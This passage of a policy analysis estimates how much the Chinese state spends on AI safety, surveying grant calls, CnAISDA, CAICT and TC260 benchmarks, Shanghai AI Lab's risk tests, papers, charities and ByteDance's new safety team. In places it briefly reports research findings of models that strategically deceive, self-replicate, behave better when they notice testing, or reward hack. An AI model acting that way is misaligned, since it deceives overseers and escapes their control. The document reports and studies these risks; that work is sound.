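Only the hallucination task is hard to classify. Teams have to build tools that catch false citations, contaminated data and experiments that couldn't work, and that leave a record an auditor can check. They also have to detect at least ten new kinds of *anquan* risk, which the guide doesn't list. The tools would judge a model's whole chain of reasoning, and a similar monitor might one day catch a model planning to deceive its users. But the targets concern scientific accuracy, such as finding at least 90 percent of false citations and cutting the average hallucination rate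 by at least 15 percent. I count the task as reliability research, but a reader who disagrees could move all three projects into the narrow column.

The agents are easier to classify, because the guide mentions "safe operation" once in the description of the work and not at all in the targets. Those targets are a 95 percent success rate, a tripling of research efficiency, 30,000 users and five scientific breakthroughs. Some of the agents would work on drug discovery and biological structures, where misuse could be especially dangerous, but the guide doesn't require anyone to test whether an agent would help a user make a pathogen.

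| Method of counting | Result |
|---|---|
| Narrow definition, by project | 0 of 43 (0%) |
| Broad definition, by project | 3 of 43 (7%) |
| Broad definition, leaving out the agents as adoption funding | 3 of 25 (12%) |
| Broad definition, by task | 1 of 6 (17%) |
| Every task that uses the word *anquan*, by project | 21 of 43 (49%) |

The same document can thus support claims that safety gets anywhere from nothing to nearly half. The last row is plainly wrong, but an automated keyword count would produce it. The defensible answers range from 0 to 17 percent, and I would report 0 percent for frontier safety and 7 percent for safety in the broad sense.

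Some prominent Chinese scientists have asked for more safety funding. In November 2023 Zhang Ya-Qin, who directs an AI institute at Tsinghua University, proposed that at least 10 percent of AI capital go to safety. Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner, signed an international call for a third of AI research funding to go to safety.

The timing of the call partly excuses its choice of tasks. Applications closed the day before Xi's speech on keeping AI "always under human control", so the project's managers couldn't have responded to it. But they already had the five-year plan, published in March, which included language on monitoring and early warning. The June call was only the first round of 2026, and a later one could include quite different tasks.

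These percentages are shares of projects, and the share of the money could be lower or higher. If each hallucination project received ¥10 million from the central government and each of the other 40 received ¥30 million, broad safety would get ¥30 million out of ¥1.23 billion, or 2.4 percent. The three hallucination teams would also be competing on the same task, under what the guide calls a "horse race" system, so the state would be funding three attempts at one kind of tool.

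## CnAISDA and the state bodies that test AI and set standards

Testing new AI models and updating safety standards is ongoing work that outlasts a research grant of a few years. The UK and the US each set up a government institute to do much of it. In China, several older bodies share the work, and eight institutions belong to CnAISDA, which represents the country abroad. No public budget shows what any of them spends on AI safety, so the best available evidence is what they do, who does it, and how much of it concerns severe harm from advanced models.

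### How CnAISDA began

The UK and the US announced their AI safety institutes in November 2023, at a summit at Bletchley Park in England. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) reports that several Chinese panellists at a Beijing conference in June 2024 liked the idea of a Chinese counterpart. It says that groups in Beijing and Shanghai then seemed to compete for the role, and that websites appeared claiming to represent a Chinese institute. In November 2024, ten founding members of an international network of safety institutes met in San Francisco. Some Chinese experts joined the meetings, but China wasn't a member. DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) attributes China's absence at least partly to the lack of a Chinese institute that could join.

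CnAISDA filled that gap on 11 February 2025 with a launch event at the Paris AI Action Summit, where academics presented the new body. More than 60 experts took part, according to *“China AI Development and Safety Association” Successfully Hosted an Official Side Event* (2025), published by Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance (I-AIIG), which helped organise the event. China had sent a vice-premier, Zhang Guoqing, to the summit, but the official delegation kept a low profile, according to Geopolitechs' *notes from the paris ai action summit*.

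Six of the eight members do research: Tsinghua and Peking universities, Shanghai AI Lab, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, and the Institute of Automation at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The other two come under the industry ministry. One is CAICT, the think tank that ranked loss of control as a medium-low priority. The other, the China Center for Information Industry Development, is a surprising choice because it has done little on AI. It coordinates more than 20 organisations, including the national semiconductor association, so Singer and colleagues suggest it may provide administrative support or speak for industrial development.

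The name also balances the two aims. "Safety" comes before "development" in the English name but after it in the Chinese one, which calls the body a "network" rather than an association.

Several of the people behind CnAISDA have worried publicly for years about losing control of AI. Andrew Yao, the Turing Award winner who wants a third of AI research funding to go to safety, told a Shanghai audience in 2024 that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated". Xue Lan, an adviser to the State Council, chaired the expert committee that published a set of ethical norms in 2021. The norms included a call to keep AI under human control at all times, five years before Xi used nearly the same words at the World AI Conference. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, has been CnAISDA's main public spokesperson, although its website didn't mention Fu in June 2025. Zeng Yi of the Chinese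 Academy of Sciences, who has briefed the UN Security Council on AI risks, runs a Beijing safety institute that isn't a member of CnAISDA.

### Government support, but no known budget

CnAISDA's address and telephone number are at Tsinghua. At its launch it had no director, and its website listed ten experts without giving their roles. DigiChina found no clear sign that CnAISDA was a government office, though ministries oversee some of its members. I-AIIG wrote that the founders had acted with the Chinese government's support, and an official from the planning commission later confirmed this publicly. Nobody has explained what the support consists of, and it could be money or only permission to speak for China.

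The British and American institutes are easier to classify than CnAISDA because both belong to their governments and test models themselves. In a comparison by Singer and colleagues, the UK institute had a budget of £50 million a year and more than 100 full-time staff. *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (Elmgren, Singer and Guest, October 2025) reported that CnAISDA had no dedicated staff, no budget of its own and no Chinese-language website.

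No public source shows that any of this has changed. I-AIIG's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on “Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure”* (2026), an account of a CnAISDA meeting in July 2026, lists the same eight members as the website did at the launch and still describes a "collaborative network". It mentions no staff, secretariat or funding. The participants discussed the "positioning and role of AI safety research institutions", which suggests CnAISDA's own role may not be settled.

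Canada, France and India also chose networks, so a network isn't necessarily a sign of weak commitment. The arrangement also spared Beijing from choosing among rival institutions. Paul Triolo, a contributor to Asia Society's report on the 2026 World AI Conference, thinks foreigners who kept looking for a single Chinese institute were asking the wrong question. China often spreads strategic technology work over several overlapping institutions, as it does with semiconductors, and Triolo sees the safety network becoming more specialised.

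The arrangement is weaker on legal authority. Triolo found little public evidence that even Shanghai AI Lab, perhaps the most capable tester in the network, can demand access to a company's model before release. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, neither the Chinese nor the US government had yet combined the technical ability to evaluate models with authority over national security.

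An estimate of safety funding should list CnAISDA's own budget as "none known". Its members pay the salaries of employees who spend time on it. If each of the ten listed experts gave it a tenth of their working hours, the total would equal one full-time job. This is only an illustration, but even five times as much would be a small team. Adding CnAISDA to an estimate that already includes safety work at Tsinghua, CAICT and Shanghai AI Lab would count the same salaries twice.

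### Meetings and commitments

CnAISDA's main work is international dialogue. Its launch document made six proposals for international cooperation, including early-warning thresholds for AI systems that could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humans". It also encouraged countries to invest more in safety research but did not specify an amount. The Shanghai action plan encouraged the same five months later.

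At the World AI Conference in July 2025, CnAISDA held several panels where Chinese and foreign experts discussed topics such as systemic risks from AI agents and technical ways to verify an international agreement. In March 2026 its experts joined a meeting at Tsinghua with the Safe AI Forum, whose researchers presented possible designs for agreements on extreme AI risks (I-AIIG, 2026). More than 70 people attended the dialogue in July 2026, including delegates from the UK, the US, Singapore and India.

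At the 2025 conference, CnAISDA also reissued the safety commitments that 17 Chinese companies had signed the previous December, with slightly more emphasis on frontier risks. Elmgren and colleagues noted that DeepSeek, which had signed the first version, was missing from the second. A reader commenting on their article called this misleading, saying that the second text was only a plan for future work, so nobody had been asked to sign it yet, and that DeepSeek and other large companies had just disclosed how they were carrying out the original commitments. If the commenter is right, DeepSeek's absence means little, but in either case the commitments do not add to public funding.

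CnAISDA isn't known to have tested a model or published research. I-AIIG writes that it will "continue to advance research on frontier AI safety evaluation", but CnAISDA's members did the work presented at the July 2026 dialogue. Yao described a Tsinghua team's progress on safety benchmarks and automated testing, and a researcher from Shanghai AI Lab presented a model for grading how well organisations manage AI safety. Yao named long-horizon loss of control as one of three main risks, with misuse and "cognitive erosion". Some members are therefore studying the right problem, but they would presumably study it without CnAISDA too.

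### CAICT's model tests

CAICT comes closest to being a regular state tester. It launched a safety benchmark in April 2024, and companies can register to have their models assessed. It planned to run the 2026 tests in June and July, then issue certificates and publish results, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. Public accounts of the tests don't include what they cost or whether companies pay for their certificates.

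In July 2025 CAICT published risk ratings for 15 models that write code, nine from Alibaba, four from Zhipu and two from DeepSeek. It rated two as high risk, nine as medium, three as low and one as "controllable". Concordia AI reported that CAICT's coding tests also showed that most models lacked adequate safeguards against misuse for cyberattacks. This testing arguably counts as frontier safety work, because a model that helps attackers break into a power grid could do severe harm.

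Other CAICT tests are closer to the regulators' usual concerns. Working with the financial technology company Ant Group, CAICT found that 6 percent of the reasoning processes it examined in DeepSeek's R1 model touched on sensitive categories, and called this a "new type of content security risk". It also reported that one Chinese reasoning model, which it didn't name, produced harmful content three times as often when testers tried to manipulate it. Most of CAICT's results are similarly anonymous, so a hospital or bank can't use them to avoid the worst models.

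In February 2026, three months after ranking loss of control so low, CAICT added it to the benchmark. Version 2.0 has a new section on frontier safety, which covers deception, self-awareness, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields. Two other new sections cover AI agents and uses in industries such as energy and finance. Concordia AI, in its newsletter AI Safety in China, calls this the most thorough overhaul of the benchmark so far. The results published in 2025 had covered only hallucinations and the security of coding models.

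Adding a risk to a benchmark takes far fewer resources than testing for it. The first results of 2026 covered agents that run on phones and other devices. These agents seldom produced harmful content, but many failed to refuse unsafe or malicious tasks. The tests planned for the first half of the year covered only some of the risks in version 2.0, and that spring it was still unclear when CAICT would test the rest. The tests that ChinAI highlighted from the call for companies concern coding models, smartphones, development platforms and automated checks of agents, and none is clearly about deception or loss of control.

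### Standards for AI safety

On 20 March 2026, TC260, the cybersecurity standards committee that later published Framework 3.0, announced a working group devoted to AI safety. Previously, a group that also covered other new technologies, including quantum computing, had been mainly responsible for the subject. Zhou Bowen, the director of Shanghai AI Lab, chairs the new group. The four vice-chairs come from CAICT, the national cybersecurity emergency team, a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security and a state centre that evaluates IT security.

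All five leaders have posts at other institutions, and TC260 has published no staff numbers or budget for the group. Zhou and CAICT's Wei Kai are also among CnAISDA's leading figures. The same few people may therefore appear in three places in a list of Chinese safety bodies, which makes the field look larger than it is.

At the group's first meeting, on 31 March, Zhou called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance" and for countries to recognise each other's test results. The priorities that TC260 published four days later were more ordinary: grading AI applications by risk, a way to assess how mature an organisation's safety work is, services that imitate human companions, agents, guardrails, and data protection. The group is also responsible for proposing a full system of AI safety standards, and the previous plan for one dates from January 2025, so frontier risks could receive more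 attention later.

The industry ministry began a separate benchmark in July 2026. The National Industrial Information Security Development Research Centre, which the ministry leads, published a notice on 13 July asking companies and experts to help build it, with applications due the next day. Chen (2026) reported in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* that the centre thinks existing frameworks can't meet the complex needs of safety governance. The centre plans to combine automated stress tests with human checks to measure hallucinations, data leaks and "jailbreaks", which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety limits.

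The benchmark will cover 31 risks in five categories. The national standard for generative AI has the same numbers, so the centre is almost certainly using the same list. If so, the benchmark will not test for help with weapons or for loss of control. One of its six dimensions is "value alignment", but a model can follow "socialist core values" in its answers and still resist being switched off. The notice, as Chen describes it, gives no budget. The ministry may not pay for all the work, because outside companies and experts will help to build the benchmark.

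Counting the items on each agenda gives a rough idea of how much of it concerns frontier risks. The narrow count includes only items that clearly cover severe harm from advanced models, while the generous count also includes items that might cover it.

| Work | Items counted | Narrow count | Generous count |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAICT's benchmark 2.0 | 6 dimensions | 1 (frontier safety) | 2 (adding agents) |
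| TC260's priorities for 2026 | 6 subjects | 0 | 2 (agents and guardrails) |
| Industry ministry's benchmark | 6 dimensions | 0 | 1 (value alignment) |

These proportions don't show how the money is divided. Suppose CAICT spent ¥60 million a year on its benchmark. An equal split would give frontier safety ¥10 million, but if CAICT had written the frontier questions and not yet run them, it might have spent only ¥1 million on them. Testing whether a model can deceive its operators or help make a pathogen could also cost far more per question than checking for banned words. Published contracts or staff lists would show the actual split, but none are known.

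These bodies can respond quickly to a risk that has already appeared. OpenClaw, a program that lets an AI agent operate a user's computer, spread rapidly in China in early 2026. The industry ministry's vulnerability database issued a warning on 5 February, and the national cybersecurity emergency team followed in mid-March. A week later the Ministry of State Security published a "Safe Lobster Farming Manual". TC260 drafted a guide to using the program safely, and CAICT worked with two universities to find and fix a flaw in it. Nobody announced new funding for this work, so existing staff presumably did it. Most of it was ordinary cybersecurity, but testers could learn skills from it that they would need for more dangerous agents.

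Standards work will probably grow. Phoenix (凤凰网) reported that Wang Ruomeng, an official at the planning commission, promised on 3 November 2026 faster AI legislation and safety standards for the whole life of an AI system. Developers and operators would have to manage risks better and disclose incidents and vulnerabilities. Companies would therefore bear much of the cost of complying, while the state would need people to write the rules and read the reports.

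### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China now has a second, much grander body for international work on AI. Premier Li Qiang announced support for a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. The founders include Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan, Brazil and Ethiopia, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026), but no major Western democracy has joined. Xinhua reported that in September 2026 China's UN ambassador, Fu Cong, told the Security Council that it was the world's first intergovernmental organisation for AI and invited more countries to join.

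Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* predicted that the new organisation, then still only a plan, would replace CnAISDA as China's main vehicle for AI safety governance. It also predicted that the internet regulator would keep to its domestic rules while the new organisation represented China and its allies abroad, including at the UN.

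The prediction looks about half right. Unlike CnAISDA, the new organisation has a treaty, a headquarters and Xi's personal backing, and it has clearly become the more important of the two for relations with developing countries. But its main task is to help those countries get AI skills and infrastructure, and it is poorly suited to comparing tests with the British or American institute because neither the UK nor the US is a member. CnAISDA held its dialogue with people from both countries two days after the signing, and I-AIIG still describes CnAISDA as representing China in exchanges with safety institutes.

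Direct talks between governments may take over more of CnAISDA's role. In September 2026 China and the US agreed to hold a dialogue on AI risks and benefits, with the next round due in November, and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Officials can make commitments that a university network can't, but they will still need expertise in model testing, and CnAISDA's members could provide it.

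No budget, staff number or schedule of member contributions for the World AI Cooperation Organization is public. As the host and main sponsor, China will probably pay a large part of its costs, but that is a guess. At the conference, Xi pledged that China would provide 5,000 training places for developing countries, but nobody has said whether the organisation will run them. If each place cost ¥50,000, the total would be ¥250 million over five years. That would mostly be foreign aid to help other countries use AI, so it wouldn't belong in a total for frontier AI safety research.

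## Shanghai AI Lab, university groups and other sources of money for safety research

Shanghai AI Lab is probably China's most important state-backed centre for research on severe AI risks. It also builds large AI models, and no public account shows how it divides its money between this work and risk research. Universities publish most of China's other safety research, and charities and companies fund some work that the state doesn't.

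### Who pays for Shanghai AI Lab

The Shanghai city government founded the lab in July 2020. The acting mayor, Gong Zheng, unveiled it at a ceremony where companies also signed investment deals worth more than ¥30 billion, according to China Services Info's *Shanghai launches dedicated AI lab at WAIC* (2020). Those deals included eight AI investment funds and 36 industrial projects, so the total does not indicate the lab's budget.

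No official budget or staff number for the lab is known. LabIndex's *PJLab*, an anonymous web profile, estimates the lab's budget at ¥5–8 billion a year and reports that it has more than 30,000 AI chips in Shanghai's Lingang area. According to the profile, a city AI fund heavily subsidises the lab, and its founding partners were Shanghai Jiao Tong University, Fudan University and the AI company SenseTime.

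LabIndex's estimate may well be too high. It would give one lab roughly as much as the whole network of State Key Laboratories received in 2019, about ¥6.5 billion. If 30,000 chips cost ¥100,000 each and last four years, they account for ¥750 million a year. Even at the lower estimate of ¥5 billion, the lab would have to spend another ¥4.25 billion a year, which would take something like 4,000 employees at ¥1 million each, or very large bills for buildings and electricity. A laboratory of that size is possible in China, but the estimate is too weak to give more than a rough sense of scale.

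The lab also helps award grants. In April 2025 the lab and the city's science commission invited proposals for basic research on "Large Models for Artificial General Intelligence", according to NYU Shanghai's *2025 STCSM Special Program on Fundamental Research* (2025). Projects on AI theory could get ¥500,000 each for one year, with up to two projects in each direction. The first direction on the list was algorithms that let robots learn on their own. These grants may already be part of the lab's own budget.

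### Safety teams in a lab that builds models

Zhou Bowen, who became the lab's director in July 2024, wants to build artificial general intelligence with strong safeguards. In a speech at that month's World AI Conference, Zhou called for AI investment to shift towards safety research, according to the Mercator Institute for China Studies' *Profile*. Zhou also proposed what the lab calls the "AI-45° Law", which holds that capability and safety should improve together, along a 45-degree line on a graph of the two.

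Nathan Labenz, who spent two weeks in China in July 2026, thinks Chinese AI is still visibly below that line, and he found that Chinese researchers mostly accept this. He described the trip in *Nathan Goes to China* (2026), an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. The law isn't a rule for dividing budgets, though, and nobody knows whether making a model safer costs a tenth as much as making it more capable or several times as much.

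The lab's safety researchers have their own centre, the Center for Safe and Trustworthy AI, alongside the teams that build the lab's Intern models. The researchers can test models early and share chips with those teams, but they answer to the same director, who has reasons to want a strong model released on time.

The costs of safety and capability research are hard to separate when one project serves both. In July 2025, Shanghai AI Lab released SafeWork-R1, which its researchers had built by training one of Alibaba's open Qwen models to reason more safely. They reported an average improvement of about 47 percent on safety benchmarks with no loss of general ability. An accountant could book the whole project as safety research, because safety was its main purpose, or assign part of it to capability, because the training also had to keep the model good at reasoning.

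### The 2025 framework and the risk tests

The lab and Concordia AI published their Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in July 2025. It explains how a developer should find, measure and reduce severe risks, and sets two kinds of threshold. A model that crosses a "yellow line", which is an early warning, needs stronger safeguards and a controlled release. If a model crosses a "red line", which marks an intolerable risk, the developer should suspend its development or deployment.

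Testers have to consider where a model operates, who or what might cause harm with it, and whether it has the abilities needed to cause that harm. A model that can explain how to make a pathogen is more dangerous on a public website than on a locked computer in a vaccine laboratory.

The lab then tested Chinese and foreign models in seven areas, from cyberattacks to collusion between AI systems. No model crossed a red line, and none crossed the yellow line for cyberattacks or for uncontrolled AI research. Some reasoning models crossed the yellow line for self-replication and for strategic deception, and most models crossed it for persuasion. The lab couldn't rule out that most had also crossed it for biological and chemical risks, and wanted more detailed study.

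Much stronger models have come out since. In version 1.5 of its tests, from early 2026, the lab gave newer models harder tasks in five of the areas and tried out some defences. Concordia AI runs separate tests, which now cover 47 models and five kinds of risk: cyberattacks, biology, chemistry, manipulation and loss of control. In May 2026 it reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control was stagnating. By August its risk indices had risen severalfold, and several models had crossed a key threshold.

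These publications are good evidence of what the lab studies. Unlike the national standard for generative AI, the lab's framework covers both weapons and loss of control. According to MERICS, the lab had earlier published benchmarks on subjects including help with weapons of mass destruction.

The publications are poor evidence of how much the lab spends on safety research. If 40 people worked on the July 2025 tests for six months, at ¥1 million a year each including overheads, staff would cost ¥20 million. Computing might add ¥5 million, bringing the total to ¥25 million, or 0.3 to 0.5 percent of the annual budget that LabIndex estimates. The lab could therefore have produced its best-known safety work with a tiny part of its money, but the tests could also be the visible part of a much larger programme. Concordia AI presumably paid its own staff for their work on the framework, so the state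 probably didn't fund all of that document.

Zhou could settle much of this by publishing how the lab divides its staff and chips between safety and model-building. These figures would be especially informative because Zhou has asked others to move investment towards safety and controls a large budget of the same kind.

### Beijing's institutes and the new safety hub

Zeng Yi's Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance opened in 2024 with support from the city government. Zeng also directs a city laboratory for "superalignment", which means keeping AI systems aligned with human goals once they are much more capable than people. The Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation leads the laboratory, and Peking University and Beijing Normal University help run it, according to Liu Chao Lab's *The Beijing Key Laboratory of AI Safety and Super Alignment was established*.

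The laboratory belongs to a "Collaborative Innovation Matrix for AI Safety Governance", which the city announced at the Zhongguancun Forum, a technology conference. The matrix may be little more than a list of existing bodies. No budget is known for the matrix, the laboratory or Zeng's institute. The laboratory's deputy director, Liu Chao, is a professor whose university presumably pays Liu's salary.

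The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a member of CnAISDA, released the FlagSafe safety platform in May 2026 with Peking University and at least five other institutions. Taibo's *Zhiyuan FlagSafe platform officially released* (2026) describes tools for attacking models, defending them and examining their inner workings. FlagSafe combines several research projects, so the partners had probably paid for some of the work before the platform existed.

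The newest Beijing body, an AI safety hub (清智人工智能安全枢纽), might not use any state money. Tsinghua University listed the hub's launch in its news on 21 July 2026. Labenz, who attended the launch at the university's College of AI, remembers hearing that neither the government nor the university provided the money, and guessed that it was philanthropic. A company could also have paid, since companies make most of China's charitable donations.

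The hub has a founding board of five, including a European professor who is taking a post at Tsinghua. It plans to host foreign researchers temporarily in Beijing and pay for its students to visit similar centres abroad. According to The Cognitive Revolution, speakers at the launch repeatedly said they were modelling the hub on Constellation in Berkeley and the London Initiative for Safe AI. Their slides carried the logos of Western safety organisations whose work they were building on, such as METR and Apollo Research.

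If the money is private, the hub shouldn't count as state funding, although Tsinghua is a public university and may still contribute rooms and professors' time. The cost of the residencies is hard to check. For example, twenty visitors at ¥500,000 each would cost ¥10 million a year, more than three times the National Natural Science Foundation's entire ¥3 million programme on generative AI.

### Counting papers instead of money

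Without budget figures, published research is the easiest thing to count. Concordia AI's monthly counts of Chinese papers on frontier AI safety have risen quickly.

| Period | Papers a month | Key research groups |
|---|---|---|
| Six months to spring 2024 | Nearly 15 | 11 |
| June 2025 | About 36 | – |
| April 2026 | 57 | 28 |

The 2024 figures come from *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), and EconoTimes reports the later ones from Concordia AI's July 2026 edition. Twenty of the 28 key groups are at universities. Shanghai AI Lab co-authored roughly one paper in ten. Labenz found 50 to 60 papers a month in Concordia AI's database in mid-2026, up from a couple a month in 2023, so April 2026 doesn't seem to have been unusual.

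Many of the papers deal with loss of control. In December 2024 researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai tested whether AI agents could copy themselves without human help. An agent running on one of Meta's open models succeeded in half the trials, and one running on an Alibaba model succeeded in 90 percent. Other Chinese teams have studied whether models behave better when they notice they are being tested, how to measure deception, and how models represent moral ideas internally. Concordia AI has also highlighted Chinese work on safer AI models for designing proteins.

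Professors do much of this research, which Labenz thinks makes it less speculative than Western work and more concerned with reliability and protecting children. One professor who had published widely on AI safety was surprised to hear that Americans discuss the probability of human extinction over lunch.

Estimating a budget from the paper count would require a cost per paper, and costs vary enormously. The Fudan team could use existing open models, so it needed researchers, a few servers and some months of work, while SafeWork-R1 required retraining a large model. If a cheap paper costs ¥200,000 and an expensive one ¥5 million, the 684 papers China publishes a year, at 57 a month, would cost between ¥137 million and ¥3.4 billion. That range is so wide that it is almost useless for judging whether the state spends enough.

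The same problem affects Shanghai AI Lab's share. The lab co-authored one paper in ten, or about 68 a year, which comes to ¥14–340 million at those prices. But if a Fudan student did the experiments and a researcher at the lab gave advice, the university probably paid most of the cost, even though the paper counts towards the lab's share.

The number of safety papers can also rise without any new money, because researchers who switch to safety from another part of computer science bring their salaries and equipment with them. AI tools also make each paper cheaper to produce by helping with coding and writing. Some of the most expensive safety work is never published. For example, a company that spends months testing a model for dangerous biological knowledge may keep the results secret for good reasons.

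The number of key groups rose from 11 to 28 in two years. That is hard to explain unless universities, which are mostly public, let more people work on safety research. The rise strengthens the case that the state funds safety research outside its named grant calls, but it can't show whether the extra amount is ¥100 million or ¥1 billion.

Comparing paper counts between countries requires even more caution. Labenz asked AI chatbots how many safety papers appear each month in the United States, or in all English-speaking countries, and got answers from 50 to a few hundred. If the true number were 150, China would publish about a third as many. Its spending could still be much less than a third as large, since salaries differ and the leading American companies do a lot of expensive work in their own laboratories.

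### Charities and independent researchers

In the United States, a few wealthy donors paid for AI safety research when most academics thought it eccentric. Chinese safety researchers outside universities and companies have had little comparable help. Nick Corvino argued in an essay for the newsletter ChinaTalk on 5 October 2026 that they have "basically no money" and few full-time jobs. EconoTimes, which summarises the essay, points out that the available figures don't measure how much independent groups receive.

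Persuading Chinese donors to fund AI safety research is probably harder than finding donors who could afford it. A study by Tsinghua's Institute for Philanthropy and the research group Yishan Data put donations in China at ¥151 billion in 2023. Companies gave about 77 percent of this and individuals 22 percent. Scientific research received ¥14.6 billion. The study has no category for AI safety, but a thousandth of the research donations would be ¥14.6 million, enough to pay about 30 independent researchers ¥500,000 each.

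Labenz's impression supports Corvino here. Chinese charities mostly provide services that everyone agrees are good, and donors prefer conventional causes to speculative ones. The legal setting encourages this preference. Corvino traces the growth of modern Chinese charity to the years after the 2008 Sichuan earthquake and calls the 2016 Charity Law a milestone in its regulation. A 2023 amendment added that charitable work upholds the leadership of the Communist Party. That wording doesn't forbid research on loss of control, which Xi has called a danger, but it gives a cautious donor another reason to choose a safe institution over an unknown group.

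Foreign donors face stricter rules under China's Overseas NGO Law. A foreign non-profit must either register a representative office or file each temporary activity through a Chinese partner. Money for a temporary activity must pass through the partner's bank account, and the partner must account for it separately. A foreign non-profit that uses neither route can't carry out or finance activities in China.

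Chinese law allows foreign money for safety research but steers it towards established institutions. A foreign foundation without an office in China needs a Chinese partner, which has to file the project, receive the money and answer for how the researchers use it. If a foundation in California wanted to give ¥2 million to three researchers in Beijing who had left their university jobs to study deceptive AI, its partner might be the university they had just left. That university might reasonably prefer to host the project itself, with its own staff.

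Politics may make a partner harder to find. Someone told Labenz that some people in China see AI safety as a Western plot to slow the country down. Labenz met nobody who believed this, and he expects the suspicion to fade as AI's dangers become more obvious. But a university official who signs for a foreign grant still has to consider colleagues who might believe it.

Corvino's other possible source of income is customers. A firm that tests models or sells monitoring software can support itself if companies will pay. Companies are more likely to pay for help passing the regulator's checks or preventing an expensive failure than for research on AI systems that don't exist yet.

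Concordia AI and the Tsinghua hub are partial exceptions to Corvino's account. Beijing-based Concordia AI has worked on severe risks for years without being part of a university or ministry, and the hub's organisers have found non-government money from somewhere. Both cases are still compatible with a shortage of money. The hub is part of one of China's best-connected universities, where Corvino would expect the money to go.

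### Company safety teams

On 13 October 2026, news broke that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, was creating a safety and alignment department in Seed, its AI research unit. Yan Lin leads the department and reports to Seed's head, Wu Yonghui, according to TechNode's *ByteDance’s Seed AI lab creates dedicated model safety and alignment department* (2026). The department will write rules for how models should behave, train models to follow them and monitor models for risks. Its work includes keeping AI agents within the limits people have authorised and reducing the risk that models help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. This work fits the definition of frontier AI safety research much better than most projects with *anquan* in their title do.

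Seed advertised ten research posts in Beijing, Shanghai and San Jose, California. AsiaOne's *China's ByteDance sets up AI safety team, launches global hiring drive* (2026) calls this a rare public disclosure by a major Chinese developer, and cites a report in the state-backed newspaper The Paper that no other Chinese frontier lab had a standalone department of this kind. Seed is also moving its Responsible AI group and some people from its Chat team into the new department. ByteDance was already paying these staff, so counting the whole department would overstate the new spending.

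Ten researchers at ¥3 million a year each would cost ¥30 million a year. Computing could cost far more, because Seed has promised the team capacity and resources "comparable to those available to frontier-model teams". If this means the same computing power per person, a small department's computing might cost a moderate amount. If it means as much as a whole team uses to train a leading model, ByteDance could spend hundreds of millions of yuan a year, more than any publicly known state programme for frontier safety. The recruitment post does not include a sum, and companies sometimes cut back on such promises when chips run short.

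Seed also wants to work with universities and have outsiders test its models. Some of ByteDance's money could therefore reach the academic groups that Concordia AI counts, and the resulting papers would look publicly funded.

Other developers have been slower to make their plans public. Chinese companies that signed safety commitments at the 2024 Seoul AI summit never published the risk frameworks they had promised, according to The Cognitive Revolution. Labenz's best guess is that Chinese companies and officials see setting standards as the government's job, so a company that published its own might seem to be overstepping. If so, companies may spend little on frontier safety until regulators ask for it, then spend a lot soon afterwards.

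Some companies already do safety work without a department for it. In October 2026 Concordia AI covered DeepSeek's efforts to stop its agents from "reward hacking", which means scoring well on a task by cheating, and Moonshot's decision to limit the hacking abilities of its Kimi model. The engineers who train the models probably did most of this work, using the same chips they use for training. State investors own shares in both companies, so a little public money may have helped pay for it, but neither company's published figures would show how much.

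## Calculating the safety share

The safety share is S / (S + C), where S is a year's safety funding and C is a year's capability funding. A state that spends ¥1 billion on safety and ¥9 billion on capability has a safety share of 10 percent.

The formula also gives the safety funding needed to reach a target share, t. Multiplying both sides of t = S / (S + C) by S + C gives tS + tC = S. Moving tS to the right gives tC = S(1 − t), so:

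S = C × t / (1 − t)

The safety share is safety funding divided by the sum of safety and capability funding. A 10 percent share therefore needs safety funding equal to a ninth of capability funding, and a one-third share needs safety funding equal to half of capability funding. Setting safety funding at a third of capability funding, an easy mistake, gives a share of only 25 percent.

### An example with the national AI fund

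The national AI fund has ¥60.06 billion in committed capital. If it invested this evenly over ten years, C would be about ¥6.0 billion a year.

| Years over which the fund invests | C, per year | S for a 10% share | S for a one-third share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | ¥12.0 billion | ¥1.33 billion | ¥6.0 billion |
| 10 | ¥6.0 billion | ¥0.67 billion | ¥3.0 billion |
| 13 (the fund's full term) | ¥4.6 billion | ¥0.51 billion | ¥2.3 billion |

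The even pace is an assumption. The fund's known investments in its first 21 months average about ¥3.1 billion a year, but it could invest much faster later.

The table also treats share purchases as if they were research spending. If the fund's real help is only 10 percent of what it invests, as in the Kling example, that help is worth ¥0.6 billion a year on the ten-year schedule, and safety would need only ¥0.3 billion a year to reach a one-third share.

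The formula adds safety money on top of capability money. If the state instead took the safety money out of the fund's ¥6.0 billion a year, a one-third share would be ¥2.0 billion, leaving ¥4.0 billion for capability.

### Who proposed a tenth or a third

The one-third target comes from a paper that leading AI researchers released on 24 October 2023, a week before the first AI safety summit. Reuters' *Governments, firms should spend more on AI safety, top researchers say* (2023) reported that the researchers wanted at least a third of AI research and development funding to go to safety and ethical use. *Science* published a version of the paper in May 2024.

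Four of the authors work at Chinese universities. Andrew Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin and Xue Lan are at Tsinghua, and Gao Qiqi is at the East China University of Political Science and Law. Yao and Zhang helped convene the first International Dialogue on AI Safety in England that month, according to the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023). Signatories to the statements from the first two dialogues asked for the same minimum of a third, *The State of AI Safety in China* reports. The Chinese signatories included the former vice foreign minister Fu Ying, the head of the AI company Zhipu and, in a personal capacity, ByteDance's head of research.

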